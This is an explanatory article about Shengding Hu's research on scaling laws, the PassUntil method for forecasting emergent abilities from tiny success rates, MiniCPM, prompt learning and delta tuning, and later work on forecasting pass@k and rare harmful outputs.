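# Shengding Hu on predicting emergent abilities and scaling small models

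## Who Shengding Hu is, and what scaling laws leave unpredicted

Shengding Hu (胡声鼎) researches large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn by predicting text. Hu did doctoral work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has more recently been listed as an author at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. While at Tsinghua, Hu led two projects, PassUntil (2023) and MiniCPM (2024), that used small models to learn about large ones.

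Such work is needed because developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but have much more trouble forecasting what it will be able to do. Its score on a test of mathematics or programming may stay near zero through several increases in size and then climb steeply. A company deciding whether to pay for a bigger model mostly wants to know what abilities it will have, and so does anyone who worries that a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

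### What the loss formula predicts

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its size is usually measured by the number of parameters, N. Hu's papers don't count the embedding tables in N. These tables turn each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers the model can work with. Leaving them out matters for small models. The larger model in *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) is listed at 2.4 billion parameters, and the embedding table would add another 0.3 billion. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens a model reads in training, which was about 1.1 trillion for each of the two MiniCPM models.

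The model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69; at one quarter it is 1.39, and at certainty it is zero. Each of the many thousands of training steps shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of those shifts. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, computation is wasted. Engineers therefore vary it during training according to a learning-rate schedule, and one of MiniCPM's main contributions is a schedule named Warmup-Stable-Decay.

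Loss falls with size in a strikingly regular way. A formula of this kind is known as a scaling law, and in its simplest form it reads

L = cN^−α + L0

Here c and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements, and L0 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Subtracting L0 and taking logarithms gives log(L − L0) = log c − α log N, which is a straight line in log N. Researchers can therefore forecast a larger model's loss by training several small models, fitting the line to their losses and extending it to the larger size.

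Hu and colleagues fitted a fuller version with a second term for data, L = C_N N^−α + C_D D^−β + L0. They trained models of six sizes between 0.04 and 2 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss at six amounts of data on five collections of text not used in training. The average exponents were 0.29 for α and 0.23 for β. With those exponents, ten times as many parameters shrink the size term to about 51 percent of its previous value, and ten times as many tokens shrink the data term to about 59 percent. Each further tenfold increase shrinks the terms by the same proportions, so returns diminish predictably.

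The shape of the loss curve is an empirical finding. The MiniCPM team tried both an exponential and a power law to describe how one 36-million-parameter model's loss falls as training computation grows, and the power law fitted better. Hu and colleagues note that the coefficients also vary from one series of models to another, so researchers can't simply apply a curve fitted to one developer's models to another's.

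### Where the forecast stops

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test score usually depends on getting one particular thing entirely right, so the two can diverge widely. For example, if a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right to score, and it gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of scoring is p^20.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all 20 right |
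|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |

The loss nearly halves between the first two rows, but an ordinary test would miss the improvement. The 70 percent model succeeds more than 800 times as often as the 50 percent model, yet on 200 questions with one attempt at each, it still has about an 85 percent chance of getting nothing right. Someone who looked only at scores would see two failures, then a low score, then a rapid rise.

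The assumption of independence is crude. A model that makes an early mistake in a calculation tends to stay wrong, and real tests mix easy questions with hard ones, which smooths the curve. But scores near zero are common. Hu and colleagues tested several openly available models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Meta's Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 1.80 percent, and the larger Llama2-13B scored 2.25 percent. It is hard to say anything about the next size up from two numbers like these. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the same two models scored 13.57 and 21.15 percent, which shows a clear advantage for the larger model.

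Scores also depend on more than model size. Falcon-40B, which a different developer trained on different data, has about three times as many parameters as Llama2-13B and scored 1.92 percent on MATH. Forecasting abilities therefore requires models that share a training recipe, just as forecasting loss does.

Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Something may really change quickly inside the models as they grow, or the change may be gradual and the test too coarse to detect its early part. PassUntil addresses the second possibility by sampling answers to a question repeatedly until very small success rates become measurable.

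### From Tsinghua to DeepSeek

Hu's doctoral supervisors were Maosong Sun and Zhiyuan Liu, both of Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology. Hu visited Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, in the summer of 2019 to do research with Jian Tang, according to a speaker biography from the third year of the doctorate (Underline, *Shengding Hu*). The biography lists Hu's interests as discovering what large language models can do and further improving their capabilities. Underline, which hosts recordings of conference talks, lists twelve presentations of papers that Hu wrote or co-wrote. Several concern measurement: OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level science problems, InfiniteBench tests models on inputs longer than 100,000 tokens, and UltraEval is a toolkit for running evaluations.

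MiniCPM was a joint effort with ModelBest, a Chinese AI company where 12 of the paper's 25 authors worked. Hu, the first author, listed Tsinghua as an affiliation. The project first appeared as a technical blog post on February 1, 2024, and the paper followed. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Hu led the project and took part in all of it. He ran the scaling experiments with Yuge Tu of ModelBest, oversaw the training of the base models and wrote the paper. Chaoqun He handled the evaluation, and Chenyang Zhao shared the analysis of how loss behaves under the new schedule.

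By the end of 2025, Hu was listed as an author on DeepSeek papers. One of them, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), addresses the connections that carry a signal past each layer of a model to the next. An earlier design had widened this path into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the DeepSeek team found that repeated mixing could amplify signals up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their solution restricts each table of mixing weights to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to one, so that mixing redistributes the signal without amplifying it. With four streams, this adds 6.7 percent to training time. Hu is sixteenth of the twenty authors and is not marked as a core contributor.

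DeepSeek-AI then used the mixing method in a much larger system. Its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The paper lists Hu under research and engineering. The list is alphabetical by first name, so his position in it doesn't indicate how much he contributed. His name doesn't have the asterisk that marks people who have left the team.

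### Earlier work: filling blanks and changing few parameters

Before turning to scaling, Hu worked on adapting existing language models to new tasks without much labelled data or computation. The usual method, fine-tuning, continues training the model on examples of the new task and adjusts every parameter.

Prompt learning instead rewrites the task as one the model already knows how to do. To find the topic of "What's the relation between speed and acceleration?", one puts "A ___ question:" in front of it and lets the model fill the blank. If "science" gets a higher probability than "sports", the topic is classified as science. The text around the blank is called the template, and the rule that links words to categories is called the verbalizer. A simple verbalizer links only one word to each category, so it ignores the answer "physics", even though that is also good evidence that the topic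 is science.

In *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021) widened the set of words that count towards each category by looking up its name in a database and adding related words. Many of these were useless, so the team dropped words that the model hardly ever predicts and words tied about as closely to other categories as to their own. They also divided each word's probability by its average probability over 200 unlabelled examples, so that common words would not score higher merely for being common. A category's score is the average over its remaining words.

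On AG's News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, the single-word method scored 75.1 percent with no labelled examples, and the full method scored 84.8 percent. Dividing by average probability raised the single-word score to 79.9, so the extra vocabulary accounts for roughly half of the gain. Without any of the filtering and correction, the longer word lists lowered the score to 55.5. The full method's advantage also shrinks with more labelled data. With 20 examples per category, the two methods scored 86.5 and 87.2. Hu was first author, shared in proposing the idea, designed the methods and ran the experiments.

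Those experiments ran on OpenPrompt, a software toolkit described in *OpenPrompt* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2021). The team built it because researchers in the area had been patching their methods into code written for ordinary fine-tuning. Users can swap the template, the verbalizer and the underlying model independently because each is a separate module. Ning Ding, Hu and Weilin Zhao contributed equally to OpenPrompt.

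The other strand leaves the wording of the task unchanged and trains fewer parameters. In *Delta Tuning*, a survey and experimental comparison on which Hu is seventh of twenty authors, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) proposed the name delta tuning for methods that train a small set of parameters and freeze the rest. Some methods insert new layers into the model and train only those. BitFit trains only the constants that each layer already adds to its output. LoRA expresses the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin ones. For a table of 768 by 768 entries and an inner width of 8, the setting in the comparison, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

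The team compared four such methods with full fine-tuning on more than 100 language tasks, using the T5 model. LoRA trained only 0.38 percent of the parameters, with a modest loss in performance. On MNLI, a test in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, LoRA scored 83.74 against 86.39 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also had the highest average over all tasks, with LoRA second.

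The same comparison contains a jump of the kind Hu later studied. Prompt tuning, which trains the fewest parameters of the four methods, adjusts only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input. It scored 35.43 on MNLI with the base version of T5, about what guessing among three options would give, and 86.12 with the next size up. Those two scores alone would suggest that the smaller model lacked the ability, but LoRA scored 83.74 with the same model, so in this case prompt tuning had failed to bring out an ability that was mostly there. Ding and colleagues observed that prompt tuning generally performs worse and learns more slowly on small models.

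### Hu's stated aims

Around 2024, in the fourth year of the doctorate, Hu described wanting to build "scalable" routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning methods that improve simply by being given more data and computation. Hu's first goal was a scaling law for abilities, under which the growth of what language models can do should be measurable and predictable. This is roughly the aim of PassUntil, and it requires more than the loss formula provides.

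Hu also called for work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check. Hu argued that developers were running out of training text and beginning to set models tasks beyond human ability, so human-made examples and human-marked answers would no longer be enough. For the same reason, Hu wanted evaluations that change over time. Hu's other proposals were longer inputs, a single model for text and other media, and enough data to train models of how the world behaves.

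Hu thinks nobody will have achieved AGI until a model can conduct scientific research independently. Under this standard, AGI depends on what a system accomplishes, so no score on a fixed set of questions would settle whether a model qualifies. Hu did not say how much human help a model could receive and still count as working independently.

Hu also offered a speculative formula for intelligence, I = −∫ E0 dE/E, where E is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E0 is its value before intelligence is applied. If one reads the integral as running from E0 down to a lower value E1, it equals E0 ln(E0/E1), so each halving of the remaining uncertainty adds the same amount to I. Hu described the definition as neither rigorous nor verified. MiniCPM and the earlier papers on prompts and delta tuning don't depend on it.

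These aims come closest to AI safety where they concern oversight. Hu's published research is overwhelmingly technical. Judging by their titles, none of the twelve presentations that Underline lists is about AI risk or governance, although the PassUntil paper includes a safety warning about abilities that grow faster than forecast.

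## PassUntil: forecasting a larger model's score from tiny success rates

PassUntil was Hu's attempt at a scaling law for abilities. One of its tests was HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 programming problems, each with automatic checks that a correct solution must pass. With one attempt per problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds ten times as often would both usually score zero, so Hu needed a finer measure.

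### Sampling until an answer passes

In *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) first checked whether small models had any measurable ability. They gave four openly available models Emoji Movie, a test of naming films from rows of emojis. Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, named none of the 41 films when it had one try at each. With 100 tries at each, it named 2 at least once, and with 10,000 it named 31. On Date Understanding, a set of 50 questions about calendar dates, it got 0, 8 and 42 right with the same numbers of tries.

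Sampling 10,000 answers to every question wastes compute on easy questions and may not be enough for hard ones. PassUntil instead checks each answer as the model produces it and stops once r answers have passed. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is PU = r/K. For example, if r is 2 and the second pass comes on the 4,000th sample, PU is 2/4,000, or 0.0005.

Measuring a success rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples on average. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They also capped K at 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for the other tests, so success rates far below 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, respectively, still look like zero.

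The team estimated the success rate by sampling answers from the model. The model assigns a probability to any given answer, but calculating the success rate directly would require adding up the probabilities of all the correct ones. This is impractical because many different programs can solve the same problem, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways.

### From token loss to a straight line

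The forecast requires a formula for how PU changes with model size, and Hu and colleagues derived one from the loss scaling law. The probability of producing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of token i is exp(−loss of token i). If each token's loss follows the scaling law, then

PU ≈ exp(−c₁N^−α₁ − L₀₁) × exp(−c₂N^−α₂ − L₀₂) × …

with one factor for each token. Three assumptions simplify this. One correct answer must be much more probable than all the others, so that its probability stands in for the whole success rate. The irreducible loss L₀ must be zero for every token, which means that a good enough model would answer with certainty. And the loss must fall with the same exponent α for all tokens. The constants then add up to a single c, and the result is the task scaling law:

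PU = exp(−cN^−α)

Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log PU) = log c − α log N. This is a straight line in log N, so one can fit it to small models and extend it to larger ones, as with loss.

Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds at a rate of 0.001 and one with 1 billion at a rate of 0.03. These rates are invented. The values of −log PU are 6.91 and 3.51, so a tenfold increase in size multiplies −log PU by 0.51, which makes α about 0.29. The rest of the curve follows:

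| Parameters | −log PU | PU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 3.51 | 0.03 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.71 | 0.067 |
| 10 billion | 1.78 | 0.17 |
| 100 billion | 0.90 | 0.41 |

On a plot of ordinary scores this would look like a late takeoff, although the rule behind it never changes.

The assumptions are strong, because programming problems rarely have a single dominant solution and some tokens in an answer are much harder to predict than others. The formula is best regarded as a plausible shape to test against measurements.

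### Bias in the estimate

The number of samples K needed to collect r passes averages r/P, where P is the true success rate. Dividing r by the average K over many repetitions would therefore give P exactly, and the first version of the paper called the PassUntil estimate r/K unbiased on this basis. But a single run gives only one value of K. The revised version proves that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed run most probable, though such an estimate can still be wrong on average.

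In this case the estimate r/K is too high on average, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.001, r/K averages about 0.0069. The median is much closer, at about 0.0014, but about one run in a hundred passes within the first ten samples, giving an estimate of at least 0.1, and these runs pull the average up. With r = 2 the average is about 0.002, still double the true rate. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise but not the bias. For r = 2, using 1/(K − 1) as the estimate would remove the bias.

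The bias could also be hard to notice. In the invented example, measuring with r = 1 would give average estimates of about 0.0069 and 0.108 for the true rates of 0.001 and 0.03. The line through those estimates forecasts 0.37 at 10 billion parameters, where the true rate is 0.17. But measuring the 10-billion-parameter model with r = 1 would give about 0.36, so the forecast would appear correct.

It is unclear whether any of this affected the published results. Hu and colleagues list scores for two HumanEval problems at six model sizes, and all twelve are multiples of 1/1600. One is 0.568125, which matches 909 passes in 1,600 samples but could not result from stopping at the first or second pass. This suggests that the team drew a fixed 1,600 samples for at least these problems, though the paper doesn't mention it. The proportion of passes in a fixed number of samples is an unbiased estimate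 of the success rate.

### Predicting the 2.4-billion-parameter models

To test the law, the team trained two series of seven models each, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. The training data was code only for the first series and a mixture of code and general text for the second. The models had roughly the same proportions at every size, and each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio then regarded as compute-optimal. The team used the six smaller models in each series to forecast the largest one's performance.

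The first of their two methods, the dataset-level fit, averages PU over all the questions for each model and draws one line through the averages. This works badly when questions differ in difficulty. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4 percent with the smallest model to 80 percent with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On a hard problem, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.8 percent. Easy problems dominate the average but have little room left to improve, and most future gains will come from problems the models have only just begun to solve.

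The instance-level fit gives each question its own c and α, forecasts each question separately, and averages the forecasts. But a hard question may have only two or three success rates above zero, or none, which is too few to fit a line to. For these questions the team used test loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the reference answer and can be measured even when every sample fails. They worked out how loss relates to PU on the easier questions, forecast the larger model's loss on each hard question, and converted that loss into a success rate. The conversion coefficient varied by test, from 0.22 and 0.23 for HumanEval in the two series to 0.43 for Emoji Movie and 0.96 for Date Understanding.

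| Test (training data) | Measured score | Dataset-level forecast | Instance-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% (9.3% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.279% | 5.191% (21.3% too high) | 4.402% (2.9% too high) |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% (9.0% too high) | 0.352% (1.7% too high) |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.2608% | 0.2381% (8.7% too low) | 0.3112% (19.3% too high) |

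The errors in brackets are relative to the measured score. The 0.05 percent error in the paper's abstract is the best of the four instance-level results. It is partly luck, since a rough calculation suggests that even with 1,600 samples per problem, chance alone would shift the measured score by a few tenths of a percent of its value. The instance-level method did better than the simpler fit on three of the four tests, but on Emoji Movie it was off by about 19 percent and the simpler fit by about 9 percent.

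These forecasts are good, but the scores they predict are very low. The largest model would nearly always have scored zero on an ordinary run of 41 Emoji Movie questions.

### How far ahead the forecast reaches

The seventh model took only about 2.5 times as much computation to train as the sixth. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The sixth model has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 30.8 billion tokens, while the seventh has 2.45 billion parameters and was trained on 49 billion tokens. Many smooth curves would give similar predictions over such a small increase, so the results are weak evidence that the law would hold for a model trained with 100 times the computation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models of 10 billion parameters or more.

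The team also removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions, including some about films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model can guess these by accident. Large and small models passed such questions about equally often. The team removed three of the 50 Date Understanding questions because the answer was already in the text. These reasons are sensible, and the team chose the questions by reading them, without using the largest model's results. But when scores are around 0.3 percent, a few easy questions can change the average a great deal, so anyone repeating the work would need to set the rules for removal beforehand.

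Guessing is a more general obstacle. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options passes a quarter of the time, which hides any small gain in ability. PassUntil therefore works only on tasks where random guessing almost never succeeds, so it can't be used on many popular multiple-choice tests.

OpenAI had already attempted a forecast across a much larger gap in computation. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Hu and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting task performance from less than a ten-thousandth, but OpenAI gives that ratio only for its forecast of loss. Hu's series could not have supported a forecast even from a thousandth, because only the 0.03-billion-parameter model used so little computation relative to the largest,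 and fitting a line requires at least two points.

OpenAI used a similar formula, in which the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems falls as a power of training computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems because the small models' success rates on them were too low to estimate. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, using the smaller models' results, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

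OpenAI disclosed neither the sizes of its models nor how many samples it drew, so outsiders can't reproduce its forecast. The PassUntil paper publicly describes a working procedure, including a way to keep the hardest problems in the forecast, but it tests the procedure over a much smaller increase in scale.

### Later forecasts of larger models

Later researchers have extended that distance. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, credit both OpenAI and Hu. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (for k = 1, the ordinary success rate). They fitted a curve to the models below a computation cut-off, forecast the score of the model that used the most computation, and repeated this with different cut-offs.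 On the GSM8K word problems, forecasts for one attempt or for 100 became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about a thirtieth.

Their formula keeps the irreducible term that Hu's derivation sets to zero. On GSM8K with one attempt, they estimated this term at about 2, which would hold the success rate below roughly 14 percent no matter how much computation went into training. Stronger models have passed that level, so the ceiling must reflect the Pythia models or the fitting. Still, the estimate shows that keeping or dropping the term matters to a long-range forecast. With about 100 attempts, the term falls to nearly zero and Hu's simpler form becomes adequate.

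Schaeffer and colleagues also made forecasts from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution instead of from compute, much as Hu had used test loss for hard questions. The fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. These forecasts were about as accurate as their other ones.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) brings the number of attempts into the straight line itself. If Q is pass@k and C is training computation, the formula is

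log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

For a fixed k, the formula has the same form as the task scaling law, with computation in place of model size. The last term allows extra attempts to help larger models more, as they did on HumanEval. The researchers fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10^21 arithmetic operations with up to 32 attempts, and it accurately forecast results they had held back.

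All of these methods need enough successes to count. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say that Hu's method of sampling until success can get a signal from weak models, but object that it takes a significant and sometimes prohibitive amount of computation. They instead make the questions easier by a controlled amount. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words masked, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one curve that predicts accuracy from training computation and the amount of help, and use it to forecast a larger model's accuracy with no help.

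Using the stronger model, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations from models trained with at most 10^20. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9 percent, while an ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. The forecast spans the same thousandfold gap as OpenAI's, with open models and published methods. Its relative error is at most about 12 percent, comparable to PassUntil's errors over a much smaller gap.

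The method needs a reference solution for each problem, and the version with a stronger model works best when the two models share a token vocabulary. It also benefits from training several copies of each small model from different random starting points. With one copy at each level of computation, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried helping the models with extra attempts, fitting the curve to pass@k. This generally improved on the ordinary fit but did worse than showing parts of the solution.

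### Forecasting more attempts by the same model

A related problem is predicting what one model will do over many more attempts than anyone has tested. This matters for safety because a failure that occurs once in a million answers will happen often in a system that gives billions.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate how success rates are distributed across a whole set of questions, so even a question with no passes contributes information. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the numbers of passes and attempts. They also direct new samples to the hardest questions, since these determine the results over many attempts. Using 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the results of drawing 10,000 samples for every question more accurately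 than earlier methods did.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed distribution of success rates across questions. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each question and passes 10 percent of them. It might have a 10 percent chance on every question, in which case ten attempts would solve about 65 percent. Or it might always solve a tenth of the questions and never the others, in which case ten attempts would still solve 10 percent. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) makes the general point that with a fixed number of attempts per question, even an unlimited supply of questions only partly determines the success rate at larger numbers of attempts. It recommends publishing the full range of outcomes compatible with the data alongside any forecast.

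In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, apply similar mathematics to harmful outputs. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model gives an unwanted response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They transform p into −log(−log p), which is Hu's quantity with the sign reversed. They then fit a straight line to this quantity against the logarithm of the number of queries, using the ten riskiest queries in the test.

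When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is much less accurate than PassUntil, whose errors were a few percent, but the forecasts cover a hundredfold increase in queries and concern events that may not have occurred once during testing. The method assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and because it relies on only ten queries, it is sensitive to which ones are in the sample.

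Measuring the probabilities can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and reweighting the results to match the original model.

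## Abilities that outrun the forecast, and the dispute over emergence

A forecast from small models works only if success rates keep following the same curve as models grow, and on some tasks they don't. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, the revised version of the PassUntil paper, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe tasks on which success rates rise faster with model size than the task scaling law predicts. They call this accelerated emergence. Forecasts based on the law would underestimate what larger models could do on these tasks.

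### Eight tasks with unusual rules

The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt shows four examples of a rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new input. In the Dates task, 2015-10-22 becomes !10!22!2015!. In Identity, the model copies a list of letters, and in 2-digits, the answer to 10 − 10 is 20. Most of the rules are odd enough that a model must learn them from the examples because it can't rely on patterns from its training data. Hu and colleagues used 20 questions per task and sampled up to 100,000 answers to each question.

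To compare the results with the law, they plotted F(N) = log(−log PU) against log N, where PU is the success rate and N the number of parameters. F falls as a model improves. There are three basic shapes:

- If F is a straight line, the task follows the task scaling law.
- If F is convex, it flattens out as models grow, so progress is slower than the law predicts.
- If F is concave, it falls more and more steeply. This is accelerated emergence.

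On an ordinary plot of scores, all three look like a sudden rise, so one can't tell them apart by eye.

Five of the eight tasks gave concave curves. The other three lacked one or two points because the models with 0.03 and 0.1 billion parameters never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The team also saw signs that larger models did worse on 2-digits, and progress slowed slightly on a task of reversing a list of letters.

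### Steps and circuits

One popular explanation for sudden abilities is that a task takes several steps and the model must get all of them right. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't cause acceleration if each step follows the law. Suppose step i succeeds at a rate of exp(−cᵢN^−αᵢ). The whole task succeeds only if every step does, so the rates multiply and the exponents add:

F(N) = log(c₁N^−α₁ + c₂N^−α₂ + …)

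The terms for quickly improving steps soon shrink, and the slowest steps increasingly determine the sum, so F flattens. The second derivative of F with respect to log N is the variance of the αs, with each step weighted by its share of the sum. A variance can't be negative, so F is convex, or straight if all the steps improve at the same rate. Multiple steps can still explain why an ordinary score stays near zero for so long, but not why it would then rise faster than the law, unless one of the steps itself accelerates.

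The team's alternative involves circuits, parts of a network that together carry out a particular computation. Suppose a model has several circuits for the same task, each following the law, and the best one decides the outcome. Then

F(N) = min(log c₁ − α₁ log N, log c₂ − α₂ log N, …)

F is the lowest of several straight lines at each model size. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster eventually overtakes the others, and from then on F falls more steeply, which makes it concave.

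Hu and colleagues describe this rule as majority voting, but their formula takes the highest success rate among the circuits. In a real majority vote, two weak circuits could outvote a strong one, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Other ways to get the same curve

The evidence for the circuit explanation is that its curves matched the measured success rates more closely than straight lines did. To produce these curves, the team assumed two circuits and replaced the minimum with a smoother version, a weighted average of the two lines that favours the better circuit. A closer fit was almost certain, because the two-circuit curve has four adjustable constants, compared with two for the straight line, and each task has at most seven model sizes. The two-circuit curve can never fit worse, since two identical circuits reproduce the straight line exactly.

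A stronger test would have been to fit the curve to the smaller models and forecast the performance of the largest, as the team did for the programming problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the accelerating tasks without forecasting them, and they call their validation of the circuit hypothesis "superficial".

Averaging over questions that vary in difficulty can also make the curve accelerate, even if no single question's curve does. For these eight tasks, the team averaged the success rates over all 20 questions before fitting, reasoning that each task tests a single skill and its questions might not vary in difficulty. The table illustrates this acceleration with invented numbers that are not from the paper. A has c = 5 and α = 0.1, B has c = 8 and α = 0.5, and N starts at 1 in arbitrary units.

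| | A alone | B alone | Two steps, both needed | Two circuits, better one decides | Two questions, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at N = 1 | 0.67% | 0.03% | 0.0002% | 0.67% | 0.35% |
| Success rate at N = 10 | 1.9% | 8.0% | 0.15% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Success rate at N = 100 | 4.3% | 45% | 1.9% | 45% | 25% |
| Fall in F from 1 to 10 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fall in F from 10 to 100 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.76 |

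A and B each follow the law, so F falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. As the theorems require, the fall slows down when A and B are combined as steps and speeds up when they are combined as circuits. But it also speeds up when A and B are just two questions in the same test, because question A provides most of the average at first and question B does later.

Lucky guesses can have the same effect. If models of every size get an answer right by chance once in a thousand attempts, that constant rate hides the early growth of real ability, and the curve steepens once real ability produces correct answers more often than chance does. Fitting a curve to each question separately would show whether performance on individual questions accelerates, but Hu and colleagues report only averages for these tasks.

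Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can also differ in ability because of the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds and tested them on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned the skill and one that had mostly failed. A plot with one model per size could therefore show a smooth rise or a jump, depending on the seeds, even where the average over all seeds changed gradually.

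Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times with different seeds. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, one group of the retrained models scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, while the other scored 25 percent or more. The groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

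Each of Hu's two series has one model per size. The team estimated its margins of error by resampling the 20 questions, so these margins don't include differences between training runs. With so few sizes, one lucky or unlucky run could change the shape of a curve.

### Memorizing and generalizing in small networks

Hu returned to circuits as second author of *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a study of very small networks trained to add two numbers, divide the sum by 113 and give the remainder. A network can memorize the sums in its training data or learn a general method that also works on new ones. Sometimes it memorizes first and generalizes only much later in training, which researchers call grokking. Larger networks needed fewer examples to generalize. A network with an internal width of 64 became nearly perfect on new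 sums after training on 3,000 examples, while one with a width of 32 needed 4,000.

The team then mixed in 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers, which a network can only memorize. Networks failed on new addition problems until they were about 1,570 times larger than addition alone had required. The number of subtraction problems made little difference. When the team gave the two tasks separate parameters, the ability appeared in smaller networks, which suggests that memorizing had been crowding out the general method. Huang and colleagues propose that something similar happens in large language models, which must store many facts while learning general skills.

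The experiment is good evidence that competition inside a network can delay an ability and make it appear abruptly. It supports the theorem about circuits only loosely, because in the theorem an extra circuit can never lower the success rate, whereas here the memorizing circuits interfered. The team also did not check whether log(−log PU) was concave, and it reported the best of three runs for each setting. Huang and colleagues note that they studied only simple algorithmic tasks.

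### Sudden abilities or coarse measurements

The wider dispute began before PassUntil. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict emergent abilities. Two points support this view. Scores on many tests did stay flat and then climb, and people often need a complete answer, since a program that almost runs is of little use.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the flat stretch comes mainly from the choice of metric and secondarily from having too few test questions. They examined OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only entirely correct answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. Testing with more questions showed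 that even the smallest models did better than chance.

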